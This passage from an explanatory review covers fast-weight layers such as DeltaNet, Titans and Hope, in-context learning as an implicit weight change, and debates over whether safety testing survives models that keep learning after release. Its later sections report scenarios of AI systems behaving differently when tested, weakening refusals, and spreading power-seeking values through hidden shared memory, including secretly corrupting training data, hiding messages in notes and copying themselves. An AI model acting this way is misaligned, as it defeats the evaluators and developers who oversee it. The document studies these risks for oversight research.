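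The matrix can hold both original memories, since W = (3, −1) returns 3 and 1. Reading the same two pairs repeatedly would move W towards that solution, and each pass would shrink the error on the first key to 36% of its previous size. But a model usually reads a text once, so how well it remembers an early fact depends on what came afterwards.

The same problem appeared in the one-weight example in the previous section, where the refusal rate fell because refusal shared a weight with another behaviour. For an overseer, the main difference is how long the damage lasts. A fast matrix normally resets to its starting value when a new context begins, but the design doesn't require this. A provider could save the matrix at the end of one session and load it in a later one.

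### Layers that train a small model on keys and values

Yu Sun, who led the image-rotation work, later built a more general version of this idea. Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, replace the fast matrix with any small model f that has its own weights W. For each token x, the layer takes a gradient step on

ℓ(W; x) = ‖f(θ_K x; W) − θ_V x‖²

The slow matrices θ_K and θ_V turn the token x into a key and a value, and the gradient step trains f to predict the value from the key. A third slow matrix, θ_Q, turns the token into a query, and the layer outputs f(θ_Q x; W). Ordinary training sets the three slow matrices so that these gradient steps help the whole network predict text. TTT-E2E instead takes its gradient steps directly on the text-prediction loss.

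Several familiar layers are special cases. If f is a matrix W and each gradient is taken at W's current value, the result is DeltaNet. The result is linear attention if every gradient is instead taken at W's starting value, with W starting at zero and a step size of ½. The gradient at zero is −2vkᵀ, so each step adds vkᵀ. Self-attention needs an f that has no weights and stores every key and value. For a query q, it averages the stored values in proportion to exp(k · q), as softmax does.

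The two memories from the worked example show how the three layers differ when the query equals one of the stored keys.

| Layer | What it keeps | First key returns (stored value 3) | Second key returns (stored value 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | Sum of outer products | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| DeltaNet | Matrix corrected after each token | 2.52 | 1 |
| Self-attention | Every key and value | 2.20 | 1.80 |

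Self-attention does poorly here only because the keys are short. If the matches between keys and queries were ten times as large, it would return 2.96 and 1.04. A model can learn to make these matches larger during training. Because self-attention keeps every pair, it can sharpen its lookups in a way that a fixed matrix can't.

Sun and colleagues tested models of 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters. In the smallest model, linear attention and the equivalent small-model layer had the same perplexity, 15.23, as the theorem predicts. Further changes to the small-model layer lowered its perplexity to 11.09. The largest gain came from computing gradients at the current weights, updated every 16 tokens, instead of at the starting weights. On books, models with these layers kept improving as the context grew to 32K tokens, while Mamba stopped improving after 16K.

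In *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026) report several results that don't fit the idea that such a layer memorises its context. They retrained a language model from scratch with the sign of the inner gradient reversed, so that each step made f worse at predicting values from keys. Perplexity improved slightly, from 16.43 to 16.19. Using the key in place of the query did no harm either (16.18). When they gave trained models extra inner steps during use, the inner loss fell but performance on the actual task got worse.

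Their explanation is that the layer is a form of linear attention even when f has several layers, as long as the last layer of f is linear and has no offset. In that form, reversing the gradient flips the sign of the values, and the slow weights can learn to flip it back. The result covers only layers that train on keys and values, so it does not apply to TTT-E2E. But it means that an overseer can't use the inner loss to measure how much a model has absorbed from a text, because a low loss, which would suggest good memory, went with worse predictions in these experiments.

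### Titans and Hope

Titans, a family of models from Google Research, combines attention over a limited window with a small neural network that serves as long-term memory. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, update the memory's weights M like this:

S_t = η_t S_{t−1} − θ_t ∇ℓ(M_{t−1}; x_t)

M_t = (1 − α_t) M_{t−1} + S_t

The loss ℓ is again the error in predicting a value from a key. Behrouz and colleagues call its gradient "surprise" because it is large for tokens that the memory predicts badly. S carries some of the surprise from earlier tokens forward, so the memory also stores what comes just after a surprising event. The slow weights compute all three coefficients from the input. The memory erases nearly everything when α_t is close to 1 and almost nothing when α_t is close to 0. A separate set of vectors holds knowledge about the task and stays fixed during use.

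The models had 170 to 760 million parameters and were trained on 15 or 30 billion tokens. At the largest size, the two best versions of Titans averaged 52.5% on a set of language and common-sense tests, compared with 48.6% for a Transformer. The advantage was much larger on tests of finding an item hidden in a long text. In one such test at 16K tokens, the best version of Titans scored 95.2%, while DeltaNet, Mamba 2 and Sun's layers all scored zero. Removing the forgetting term α worsened perplexity more than removing any other single component of the memory.

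In *Titans Revisited*, Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) reimplemented Google's Titans model because Google had not published its code, and their results were more mixed. The memory module raised a ranking score in a film-recommendation task from 0.34 to 0.44, but an established model did slightly better. In another test, they froze the rest of the network and updated only the memory on news articles. After 50 passes, accuracy had changed only in the fourth decimal place, and it then slowly declined. They suggest that the frozen layers kept producing keys and values that no longer suited the changing memory. The test used a small model and short text chunks, and repeated passes over a corpus differ from reading one long document. Still, the result is a counterexample to the assumption that a model whose weights change during use must be learning something.

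Hope goes further by letting the model change how it learns. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) describes an ordinary Transformer as having two extreme update rates, with attention adapting to every token and the MLPs never changing after training. Hope adds a chain of MLPs that update at different rates between these extremes. The fast ones adapt and forget quickly, while the slow ones keep information for longer.

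Hope also replaces attention with a version of Titans that modifies itself. In Titans, fixed slow weights produce the keys and values and set how strongly to write to memory. In Hope, these components are also memories, and they change as the model reads. *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself* (2022) describes an earlier version of the idea, in which a single matrix generates its own updates. According to *VisionHOPE* (2026), Hope has five connected memories, which store content, produce keys and values, and control the learning rate and retention. That paper adapts the design to images and limits the step size because unrestricted updates were unstable.

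*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* reports that the largest Hope model had 1.3 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens. The researchers also replaced the MLPs in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with the multi-speed chain, kept its attention, and trained it on 15 billion more tokens. In one test, this kind of model had to learn two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other from its context. With ordinary in-context learning, most of what was learned of the first language was lost once the second was introduced. With three update speeds, the model did nearly as well as if it had learned only one language.

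A fine-tuned Hope scored above 90% on a reasoning test with 10 million tokens of text, while GPT-4 failed at around 128K to 256K tokens. The comparison favors Hope because GPT-4 dates from 2023 and was not fine-tuned for the task. Transformers with full attention were still better than Hope at short recall tasks and at finding hidden items.

Hope is harder to test than DeltaNet. An evaluator can inspect DeltaNet's slow weights and know the rule that updates its fast matrix. In Hope, almost all the parameters can change during a session, including those that set the learning rate, so measuring how strongly the model learns at the start won't show how strongly it learns an hour later.

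### Delta-rule layers in released models

Titans and Hope are research models, but simpler fast-weight layers are already in models that anyone can download. One such layer, Gated DeltaNet, combines the delta rule with a forgetting term. Tandon and colleagues name Kimi Linear, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, as a large-scale test of this layer. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, also from 2025, uses Gated DeltaNet in three of every four layers and attention in the fourth.

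Many other efficient models also rewrite a matrix as they read, though not always by the delta rule. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) shows that Mamba 2, RetNet and several others fit the same general form, each with its own update rule. NVIDIA's Nemotron-H uses Mamba 2 layers. The hybrid models in Saka's experiments, where extra gradient steps brought almost no benefit, also had layers of this kind.

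How much these layers remember depends heavily on the test. In Tandon and colleagues' passkey test at 128K tokens, a model with Gated DeltaNet layers and an 8K attention window scored 7%, the same as a model with only the window. Kimi Linear and Qwen3-Next keep some full attention layers, which can look up exact details that a fixed-size matrix loses.

Developers usually treat a fast matrix as part of the model's "state" and count only the slow weights as parameters. A model can therefore have frozen weights in the usual sense and still contain matrices that change with every token. For an overseer, the size of the matrix, what can write to it, and when it resets matter more than what it is called.

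### In-context learning as an implicit weight change

An ordinary Transformer has no fast matrix of this kind, but its context can have the same effect as a change to its weights. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, give an exact formula for the change. They consider an attention layer followed by an MLP whose first weight matrix is W. For a token x, let a(x) be the output of the attention layer without the context C, and a(C, x) its output with it. The MLP receives a(C, x) and multiplies it by W. It would compute the same thing without the context if W had gained

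ΔW = W(a(C, x) − a(x)) a(x)ᵀ / ‖a(x)‖²

Multiplying ΔW by a(x) cancels the ‖a(x)‖² and leaves W(a(C, x) − a(x)). Adding W a(x) gives W a(C, x), which is what the model computes when the context is present. The formula works whenever a(x) is not zero. Many other changes to W would give the same output, but Dherin and colleagues prove that this one is the smallest, measured by the sum of its squared entries.

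Suppose W = (1, 1), a(x) = (1, 0), and the context changes the attention output to (1, 2). W then gives 3 instead of 1. The formula gives ΔW = (2, 0), and the new matrix (3, 1) also gives 3 when applied to (1, 0).

Real Transformers also have skip connections, which add a layer's input to the MLP's output. The equivalence then requires changing an offset in each block as well as W. Dherin and colleagues trained a 10-layer Transformer on linear regression, which means fitting a straight-line relationship to example pairs. With both changes, they reproduced its outputs to within about one part in a million.

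The formula is exact, but the change it gives is different for every token the model processes. In the small example, take another token y with a(y) = (0.6, 0.8), and suppose that the context does not affect it. The output should still be 1.4, which W gives, but the matrix (3, 1), which was right for x, gives 2.6. In general, no single new set of weights has exactly the same effect as a context. Dherin and colleagues found that one fixed change could approximate a context's effect on many tokens, but they tested this only in a single-block model on linear regression.

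The change also disappears with the context, because the model never computes or stores ΔW. Deleting a document from the context therefore undoes its effect on the model, whereas deleting it after a gradient step would not.

### Does the model run gradient descent?

Dherin and colleagues also show that, as tokens arrive one by one, the implied weights follow a sequence that looks like gradient descent. They note that this form is mostly a matter of algebra. If each step adds some matrix G to the weights, the sequence can be written as gradient descent by choosing a loss at each step whose gradient is −G/h, where h is the step size. The formula holds even for an untrained model with random weights.

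Earlier researchers made a stronger claim, which is easiest to see with linear attention. Suppose a prompt contains example pairs (x₁, y₁) to (x_n, y_n) and then a new input x. A linear model with weights w predicts w · x. If w starts at zero, one gradient step of size η on half the summed squared errors gives w = η Σ y_i x_i, and the prediction is

w · x = η Σ y_i (x_i · x)

This calculation is linear attention, with the example inputs as keys, their outputs as values and the new input as the query. A model can therefore produce exactly the answer that a gradient step on its examples would give, without changing its slow weights.

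Johannes von Oswald and colleagues (2023) found that linear Transformers trained on such problems learn to make updates of this sort, as Dherin and colleagues recount in their review. Akyürek and colleagues (2023) showed that Transformers can imitate gradient descent and ridge regression, a way of fitting a line that penalises large weights. Others have proved that simplified models reach the best solution. Dherin and colleagues add some evidence from Transformers with ordinary softmax attention. In models trained on linear regression, the implied weight changes pointed in much the same direction as gradient steps on the same examples and lowered the error similarly.

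Most of the proofs assume linear attention, often with a single head, and prompts made of input-output pairs from a simple mathematical function. They show that a Transformer can carry out gradient descent, not that a chatbot does so when it reads an email. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi examined in a 2024 position paper whether pretrained Transformers learn this way at all. Another difficulty is that the sum in the formula above doesn't depend on the order of the examples, but a real language model's answers can change when someone shuffles the examples in a prompt.

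A competing explanation is that the examples mainly show the model which of its existing skills to use. Xie and colleagues (2022) describe in-context learning as Bayesian inference, in which the model uses the prompt as evidence about which task it faces. Min and colleagues (2022) found that replacing the correct labels in a prompt with random ones did not hurt performance much. This counts against the gradient-descent account, since a model that trained on wrong labels should give wrong answers. But Wei and colleagues later found that larger models start to follow switched labels.

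So larger models probably do some of both, and the mixture may depend on the task. If a prompt only picks out a skill the model already has, evaluators could in principle find that skill before release. But they would also have to consider what users might put in their prompts if a prompt can teach the model a new skill.

### What "frozen" guarantees

Freezing a model's weights fixes how it turns a whole input into probabilities for the next token, but its answer to a question can still change because the question is only part of the input. Pacchiardi and colleagues' stricter standard for "frozen" accounts for this difference.

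Frozen weights are still useful to an investigator. With the same weights and the same full context, the model gives the same probabilities, apart from small numerical differences, so anyone who has both can rerun a suspicious conversation. But a delta-rule model rewrites its fast matrices at every token without changing its weight file, which would be identical before and after a long conversation. To find out why the model gave a particular answer, a developer would need the weights and either the full text of the conversation or a saved copy of those matrices.

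## Three views on whether oversight survives adaptation

A released model can change through its weights, its fast matrices or its context, and researchers disagree about how this affects oversight. Some argue that tests and safety training designed for frozen weights will fail once models learn from their users. Others reply that behaviour was never fixed, because context and memory already change it, and that evaluators should study how a system develops over time. A more hopeful group thinks developers can keep adaptation small, reversible or written in plain text, and have commercial reasons to do so. Some people supply arguments for more than one of these views.

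### Tests that go out of date

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative illustrates the worry with a government institute that tests a model M and writes a report on it before the developer releases M. If M keeps learning from its users, they will soon be using M′ and then M″, while the report still describes M. The initiative says the evaluation has a "half-life", since each conversation may move the model a little further from the version the institute tested.

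Suppose a coding assistant passes its tests on malware, exploits and secure coding. Over the following months, security researchers discuss vulnerabilities with it for legitimate reasons, and it gets better at exploiting them. It might learn to recognise the formal, systematic wording of test prompts and behave more cautiously when it sees them. Its refusals could also weaken without anyone attacking it.

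That last change could come from ordinary complaints. When the assistant refuses a request, the user may reply that they are a penetration tester, someone companies pay to look for weaknesses in their systems. Most people who say this are telling the truth. If the updates reward whatever satisfies users, the assistant learns that giving in after a complaint is usually rewarded. If 1,000 users push back and 990 of them have good reasons, helping everyone pleases those 990 and also the ten attackers. The attackers' victims take no part in the conversation, so the feedback doesn't show that the assistant made a mistake.

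Chan argues that current evaluations cost too much to repeat continually as a model adapts, and so does the reinforcement learning that developers would need to restore any behaviour the model had lost. In one of her scenarios, half of the world's adults have a personal assistant that keeps learning about their lives, so there would be close to three billion separate models to test. Chan and the Oxford initiative both point out that a model that trains on its interactions would also train on the test prompts, so frequent testing could make it better at passing tests without making it any safer.

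Chan doesn't think any of this is inevitable. If researchers solve continual learning (learning that continues and accumulates after release) in the right way, models would learn new things without changing their old values. She borrows the philosopher W. V. Quine's picture of a person's beliefs as a web, in which experience easily changes the beliefs at the edge but hardly affects those near the centre, such as the rules of logic. She asks whether neural networks could have a similar core, and how developers could make sure it contains the right values.

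### Training data that nobody chose

*Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* (2026), a series of posts by Subramani and Arike on the forum LessWrong, also raises a concern about where the new training data comes from. In the post *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, they note that a company can choose its post-training data carefully, removing exercises that reward bad behaviour and adding examples of good behaviour. But after release, the data comes from whatever work the model is doing. They describe this as a new phase of post-training whose objective is to do well at the job.

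Jobs change people in similar ways. Staff who bill by the hour can become less honest about how they spend their time, and salespeople often get better at manipulating others. Subramani and Arike cite an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs of AI writing. The agent was learning to satisfy its user, who wanted help with something a teacher would object to.

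Safety training has so far been the last step to change a model's weights, which Subramani and Arike call the last-mover advantage. It loses that advantage if the model keeps learning after release.

Data filtering loses much of its value for the same reason. A model can learn only a limited amount from documents that users paste into its context, but one that permanently retained what it learned could study the whole subject. The developer could filter what the model learns from during use, but an attacker could supply the material one item at a time, which is harder to detect than a harmful dataset uploaded all at once for fine-tuning.

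A refusal might also fail without being weakened. Samuel Knoche's *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* observes that safety training relies on the model's own categories, such as deception or harm. Later learning may shift those categories. For example, a model that refuses to help with stalking might spend months working for a debt-collection agency, where finding people who don't want to be found is routine. A request to locate a former partner could then look like ordinary work, and the model would help even though it still refused everything it classed as stalking.

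### Values revised through reflection

A model might also change its values by reasoning about them. Subramani and Arike discuss the researcher Richard Ngo's idea of value systematization, in which an agent comes to see its earlier values as special cases of simpler, broader ones. Ngo's main example is utilitarians, who start with much the same moral intuitions as everyone else and end up caring mainly about maximising welfare. This kind of reasoning has led people to extend moral concern to animals, but an extreme version could recommend killing everyone to end all suffering.

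An AI model may not question its goals. It can think about how to reach a goal without asking whether the goal is worth reaching, and developers could train it not to question its instructions. Subramani and Arike reply that planning often involves asking whether a subgoal is worth pursuing, so even an agent trained purely for capability will have the habit of questioning goals. They admit that this habit may never extend to the agent's most basic goals, and that several other researchers disagree.

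They do list some things that could extend it that far. A model trained to be helpful, harmless and honest will meet cases where these aims conflict, and it may resolve them by ranking one aim above the others. Developers may also ask models to reflect. Anthropic's constitution for Claude describes the character the company wants the model to have, and expresses the hope that Claude will endorse its values after careful thought. Highly capable agents will also face situations where nobody has clear preferences, and will have to work out what people would want.

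The last trigger is a change in the model's beliefs about the world. The philosopher Derek Parfit concluded that personal identity is nothing more than psychological continuity. He then argued that it makes no sense to care greatly about one's own future welfare and not at all about other people's. A model that valued conscious welfare might similarly come to believe that consciousness, as people usually understand it, does not exist. It could then keep valuing something close to the old idea, value something else instead, or decide that nothing has value.

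Any capable model could reason like this within a single conversation, but a chatbot without memory loses its reflections when the chat ends. A model that adapts can save them in notes or weights and continue from them in the next session. Some revision of a model's values would be welcome, since a model with conflicting values has to resolve the conflict somehow. Subramani and Arike hope that character training, which aims to give a model stable traits and values, will become strong enough that reflection does not override it.

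### Values that spread through shared memory

Providers run many copies of a model at once, and it would be inefficient for each copy to learn alone. Subramani and Arike therefore expect copies to share memories or even weight updates. Coding agents that read the same instructions file are an early example.

In Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* (2025), Alex Mallen explains why shared memory could be dangerous. Unlike most values, a desire for long-term influence gives a model a particular reason to shape what later copies value. Values of this kind are therefore especially likely to spread through shared memory, and many of them are dangerous.

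In Mallen's example, an AI model sometimes objects to how its developer treats AI systems, usually with little effect. Occasionally, though, a copy writes a prominent note about AI welfare in a memory bank that humans can't read, and copies that read the note become more inclined to act on it. Their concern for AI welfare could eventually become strong enough to motivate them to take power over the developer, for instance by secretly corrupting the training data for future models.

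Tests before release could easily miss this. Suppose one copy in 10,000 starts with the dangerous value. An audit of 1,000 runs would have about a 90% chance of missing it. If the share of affected copies then grew by half every day, it would reach a third of all copies in 20 days. A larger audit would help only partly. Mallen argues that evaluators can't recreate the history behind a real memory bank. They might fill one with the right number of invented notes, but they couldn't simulate the months of use that determined which notes survived.

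It is uncertain whether the share would grow at all. A commenter on the Alignment Forum version of the post expects selection among text memories to be less intense and more benign than reinforcement learning. The commenter thinks power-seeking values are very unlikely to emerge during use if training has not produced them. They grant that this is less reassuring if the developer fought such values hard during training and did nothing about them afterwards. Mallen himself calls the risk speculative and says nobody has seen a clear example.

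Adele Lopez has described a looser precedent, in which chatbot personas persuade users to share "seed prompts" that recreate the same persona in other people's chats. These personas need people to spread them between conversations, whereas a shared memory bank would let copies influence each other directly.

### Behaviour was never fixed

Neither reflection nor shared memory requires a gradient step. A model with frozen weights could write down a revised value, and other copies could read it. This fits Pacchiardi and colleagues' argument that models were never as fixed as the usual description implies, since conversations and memory features already change how they behave. Updating weights during use would add to that change. If they are right, evaluators who plan to change their methods only once products update their weights are already late.

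Pacchiardi and colleagues describe a system at any moment by its capabilities (what it can do) and its propensities (what it tends to do). Each turn of a conversation and each new session can change both. They call the resulting path a behavioural trajectory and want evaluators to test the trajectory rather than only its starting point. Evaluators would need to find out which behaviours a system could reach, how likely it is to reach them in ordinary use, and how easily an attacker could push it there.

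A list of what a system has experienced isn't enough to predict how it will behave, because the order of the experiences can matter too. In the previous section's two-memory example, if the delta-rule layer stores 3 under the first key and then 1 under the second, the keys return 2.52 and 1. If it stores the same pairs in the opposite order, they return 3 and 2.44. Similarly, two assistants with the same starting weights and the same set of conversations could behave differently if the conversations came in a different order.

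Some possible changes are obvious, such as a model gradually ceasing to refuse harmful requests or getting worse at its job after many sessions. Others are harder to anticipate. Changing one propensity can affect another that seems unrelated, so a model that learns to be more agreeable about coding style might also become more willing to help with dangerous requests. Getting better in one field may also improve a model's abilities in a very different one.

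Pacchiardi and colleagues doubt that output filters can catch whatever goes wrong. They expect filters to still block clearly harmful answers, but to miss some new abilities and tendencies or detect them too late. They also argue that when developers fine-tune and attack a model before release to explore how it might behave, these exercises leave out information about the particular setting in which the system will learn. Developers could also borrow from older research on online learning, where researchers run a full set of tests after every step. That works for a system that learns a few well-defined tasks in sequence, but not for a general-purpose model that learns separately from each user.

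Treating context, notes and weights as parts of one changing state can obscure how much harder some are to repair than others. A developer can delete a bad note, but the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compares removing the same influence from the weights to brain surgery. The initiative does not count memory and retrieval as continual learning. It agrees with those who treat all three as one state that testing a model once before release will not be enough for systems that learn. They disagree about whether the serious problem begins with weight updates or already exists in ordinary products.

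### Adaptation that people can read and undo

If the difference between notes and weights is that notes can be repaired, developers could try to keep everything a model learns in a repairable form. Subramani and Arike, who supply much of the case for pessimism, say that all the risks they describe are much more severe when updates are inscrutable and unbounded, meaning that the model can move arbitrarily far from the version that evaluators tested. With limits on the updates and a readable record, a developer could notice a worrying change and remove the memories that caused it.

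They also think a model that learns during use has some advantages over one that never learns. A monitor could check what the model has saved to memory as well as what it is doing now. When the model makes a mistake in an unfamiliar situation, the developer could correct it quickly instead of waiting for the next version. And a model that remembers its own actions could explain them better, if it is honest.

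The pseudonymous post *Prosaic Continual Learning* (HunterJay, 2026) argues that text will also be good enough commercially. After each task, the model writes short memories, such as "this company prefers German", which always stay in its context, and longer documentation, which goes into files it can open when needed. Coding agents already work roughly like this, though HunterJay thinks current models are not very good at it. The model has to guess what a fresh copy won't know and explain it in as few words as possible.

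Developers could train this skill with reinforcement learning. One copy would finish a task and write notes, a second copy would attempt another task with those notes, and the reward would depend on how well both did. Some of the later tasks would be unrelated to the first, so models would also learn when to ignore their notes.

HunterJay estimates how long the space for memories would last. Suppose the context window holds 1 million tokens and a task needs 500,000, which leaves 500,000 for memories. At ten tasks a day and 1,000 new tokens per task, that space fills up in 50 days. By then the developer may have released a better model, which can compress the old notes and carry on. If the model writes only 1,000 tokens a day, the space lasts 500 days.

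Notes have practical advantages too. A company with its own trained weights would have to repeat the training for each new model, but it can give its notes to a new model immediately. Notes also avoid the cost of serving separate weights for each customer, and they keep private information out of training. HunterJay also thinks a month's record of one job contains too little data for fine-tuning to teach a model much that is new.

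But text isn't automatically readable. HunterJay, whose training method penalises long memories, warns that this penalty could produce dense notes that people find hard to follow, which would make them harder to check. Mallen adds that models might hide messages in text that looks innocent, and that developers who insist on readable memory may lose out to those who don't. Text is also easy to copy. Subramani and Arike cite a scenario in which an agent reproduces itself by copying the files that define its personality, which would be far simpler than stealing a model's weights.

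Competition could also override companies' commercial reasons to prefer readable notes. Subramani and Arike think companies are somewhat unlikely to offer the public models with unbounded, opaque updates, but they expect such models to appear with open weights once continual learning is widespread. If those models turned out to be much more capable, companies might have to offer similar ones.

### Can notes replace learning?

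The hopeful view depends partly on how much a model can learn from text. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* estimates that 1 million tokens cover at most half an hour of an agent's work recorded as screenshots, and that eight months would take about 10 billion. If text and audio are enough, around 40 million tokens might hold several months of experience. HunterJay's method needs far less space because the model stores summaries, but a summary contains only what the model recognised as important at the time.

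Steven Byrnes (2026) thinks the problem is more fundamental than a lack of space. In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, he distinguishes keeping track of information from building new knowledge. He argues that no set of notes could turn a 15-year-old into a world expert without the 20 years of learning in between.

Byrnes's main argument is a thought experiment. A developer removes all linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices, from a model's training data, then puts several linear algebra textbooks in the trained model's context. He predicts that the model would be unable to solve difficult problems that go beyond the books. Each sentence connects ideas that are new to the model, and it needs some of those ideas to understand the others. A student would study for weeks, and her brain would change until the sentences made sense, but the model's weights would not change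 as it read.

Byrnes connects this to how Transformers work. When a model computes a token, information passes only from earlier layers to later ones. To follow a passage on eigenvectors (the directions that a matrix stretches or shrinks without turning), the model first has to make sense of matrices, then of matrix multiplication. These steps have to happen in order, and the model may not have enough layers for all of them.

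A commenter objected that models can get around this limit by writing. A model can work out one idea and write a good explanation of it, which its early layers can read when it computes the next token. Byrnes answered that the unchanged weights must still understand the explanation from scratch, like any other page of the textbook. The commenter thought that reinforcement learning might teach models to write explanations especially suited to themselves, and that saved activations from earlier text can do much the same job as updated weights. The formula from Dherin and colleagues partly supports this last claim, since it shows that any effect of context on one token equals the effect of some weight change, but it doesn't show that a context can produce every change that long training can.

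Nobody had run the linear algebra experiment when Byrnes wrote. He also mentioned that mathematicians had seen few useful new concepts from language models. AI has since advanced so much in mathematics that this observation is now weak evidence, but the thought experiment does not depend on it. Existing methods of updating weights during use don't clearly do what he has in mind. For instance, models mostly learned style and vocabulary from the gradient steps in Saka's experiments. Byrnes doubts that language models can keep inventing new fields by any method. He claims only that if they can, they will need to update their weights.

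HunterJay's claim is about most ordinary work and Byrnes's is about the hardest research, so both could be right. An office assistant might then rely on notes while a developer's internal research system updated its weights. Subramani and Arike find a similar outcome plausible, in which companies keep systems that update their weights mostly to themselves and release tested snapshots. In that case, the learning that is hardest to inspect would happen in the most capable systems, to which outsiders have the least access.

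A model could also adapt through both context and weight updates. *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, a 2026 conference talk by Chan, discusses tests of whether context can help a model identify its current task, so that weight updates can be more targeted and erase less. HunterJay imagines a model that keeps new information in a buffer. Every hour, the system trains a copy of the model on the useful lessons, then swaps the copy in. Someone could at least test the new weights before each swap.

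### Where the real disagreements lie

Much of the dispute depends on how far context alone can shift a model's behaviour. If months of notes can weaken refusals as much as months of training can, Pacchiardi and colleagues are right that the problem already exists, and text-based memory is less safe than its supporters hope. If notes have only small effects, frozen weights protect users more than Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest.

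Whether weight updates add to the effect of context is a separate question. The Oxford initiative's case depends on the updates adding something important, either a larger change or one that is harder to reverse. The fairest comparison would give two copies of a model the same experiences, one through its context and the other through gradient steps.

People also disagree about what pre-release tests can certify. The Oxford initiative thinks they describe a system only as it is when tested, while Pacchiardi and colleagues hope evaluators can also learn how it is likely to change. Mallen's argument about memory banks suggests that even the best tests will miss some of these changes.

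Looking inside the model might help if tests of behaviour can't keep up with its changes. The Oxford initiative suggests checking that the mechanisms behind refusal are still there after each batch of updates. Knoche's concern about shifting categories applies here too, because a mechanism could survive while the requests that trigger it change.

Finally, the hopeful view depends on a cap on how far the weights can move and on readable notes. The cap is useful only if small movements can't cause large changes in behaviour, and someone has to read the notes. Developers would also have to keep both safeguards even if a competitor's model learned faster without them.

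## How far behaviour shifts when only the context changes

Researchers have tested how much a model's behaviour shifts after it reads or discusses something while its weights stay the same. They have used debates, whole books, real coding sessions, transcripts from people in distress and small sets of bad examples. Some models changed their answers to most of the questions, while others showed no detectable change.

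### Asking before and after

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models the same questions before and after text built up in their context. The text came from four activities. In debates, two models from different families argued opposite sides for ten rounds. In persuasion, one model tried to change the other's position with an assigned technique, such as presenting facts or appealing to empathy. In reading, a model read and summarised up to 80,000 words of a political book or speech. In research, a model searched the web for material about the same works and wrote a report.

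To measure stated positions, the researchers made each model choose between two opposing statements. They measured behaviour by asking what the model would do or by giving it software tools. In one tool task, the model worked at a border checkpoint, where it could inspect applications and had to approve or deny each one. A second model judged which political position the decisions implied.

The table gives the share of items on which each model's answer changed.

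| Model | Debate: position | Debate: behaviour | Reading: position | Reading: behaviour | Research: position | Research: behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% | 13.5% | 10.1% | 1.7% | 9.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9% | 40.0% | 18.4% | 17.8% | 10.6% | 14.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% | 12.2% | 9.1% | 10.1% | 8.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 17.8% | 6.7% | 15.6% | 5.3% | 10.8% |
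| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2% | 23.3% | 10.8% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 13.0% | 25.6% | 9.5% | 23.6% |

Persuasion changed GPT-5's stated positions more than debate did. When the other model relied on facts and data, GPT-5 changed its position on 72.7% of items.

For the debates and persuasion, Geng and colleagues used 30 safety requests and 30 moral dilemmas, which they chose because the paired models disagreed about them. These percentages are therefore not general error rates, and GPT-5 would presumably change its answers to ordinary questions much less often. The reading and research tests used 51 political questions, on subjects such as gun control and rent control, so GPT-5's drop from 54.7% to 1.7% reflects different questions as well as different activities. A fairer comparison is between the 13.5% after reading and the 1.7% after research. Geng and colleagues suggest that research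 had less effect because the agents kept only short excerpts and summaries of what they found.

When another model tried to persuade GPT-5 or Claude, most of the change in stated positions came in the early rounds, but behaviour kept changing as the conversation went on. An evaluator who stopped after two rounds and only asked for opinions would have missed much of the change in behaviour. When models read conservative books, shifts generally grew as the excerpt grew from 5,000 to 80,000 tokens. With progressive books, a shift usually appeared early or not at all. The models already leaned progressive on most of the questions, so they had less room to move in that direction.

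### How much of the shift is chance?

A model can give two different answers to the same question even if nothing happens in between. If it picks one side with probability p each time, two independent answers differ with probability 2p(1 − p). That is 18% when p is 0.9, and 50% when the model is evenly split.

Geng and colleagues do not report a control in which they simply ask each question twice. For reading, they test whether the share of changed answers is above zero, but this share can never be negative, so random variation alone would push it above zero. Some of the smaller shifts could therefore be mostly chance. GPT-5's behaviour changed on 10.1% of items after reading and 9.9% after research, although reading had a much larger effect on its stated positions.

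The largest shifts are harder to attribute to chance. Independent answers to a two-way question differ at most half the time on average, so chance could hardly account for answers changing 72.7% of the time. The models also rated their agreement from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted movement away from a model's original side as positive. Grok 4 moved by 54.7 points on average after reading Russell Kirk's *The Conservative Mind*. After each of the seven progressive texts, its average movement was between −1.0 and 1.2 points. Random variation would not produce this difference between conservative and progressive texts.

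The debate results are less clear. GPT-5's ratings moved an average of 29.2 points away from its original side, but a model that picked a rating of 20 or 80 at random each time would average a 30-point shift without any debate. GPT-5 may have been much more consistent than that, which could easily have been checked by asking for each rating twice with no debate in between.

### Good arguments and broken guarantees

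Users should want some of these changes. In one dilemma, street artists have a permit to gather in a public square but lack one for amplified sound because the city has a backlog. A model that changes its recommendation after hearing a good argument about sleeping neighbours has done nothing wrong. In the safety debates, Claude often refused the request and argued that it was harmful, so some of GPT-5's changes were probably towards greater caution.

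A change matters more for oversight when it breaks a property that the developer tested and that people rely on, such as refusing to write malware or discouraging suicide. A change is also worrying if the model was given no reason for it. To test for this, Geng and colleagues redacted the sentences most relevant to each question from the texts the model read. In a small test with conservative texts, Grok 4 changed its position 90.0% of the time with the full text, 86.7% with ten sentences removed and 90.0% with 200 removed. They conclude that the overall framing of a text matters more than its specific arguments. But they picked the sentences with an automatic similarity score, and a long book may make the same case in passages that score low.

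### Drift in long conversations

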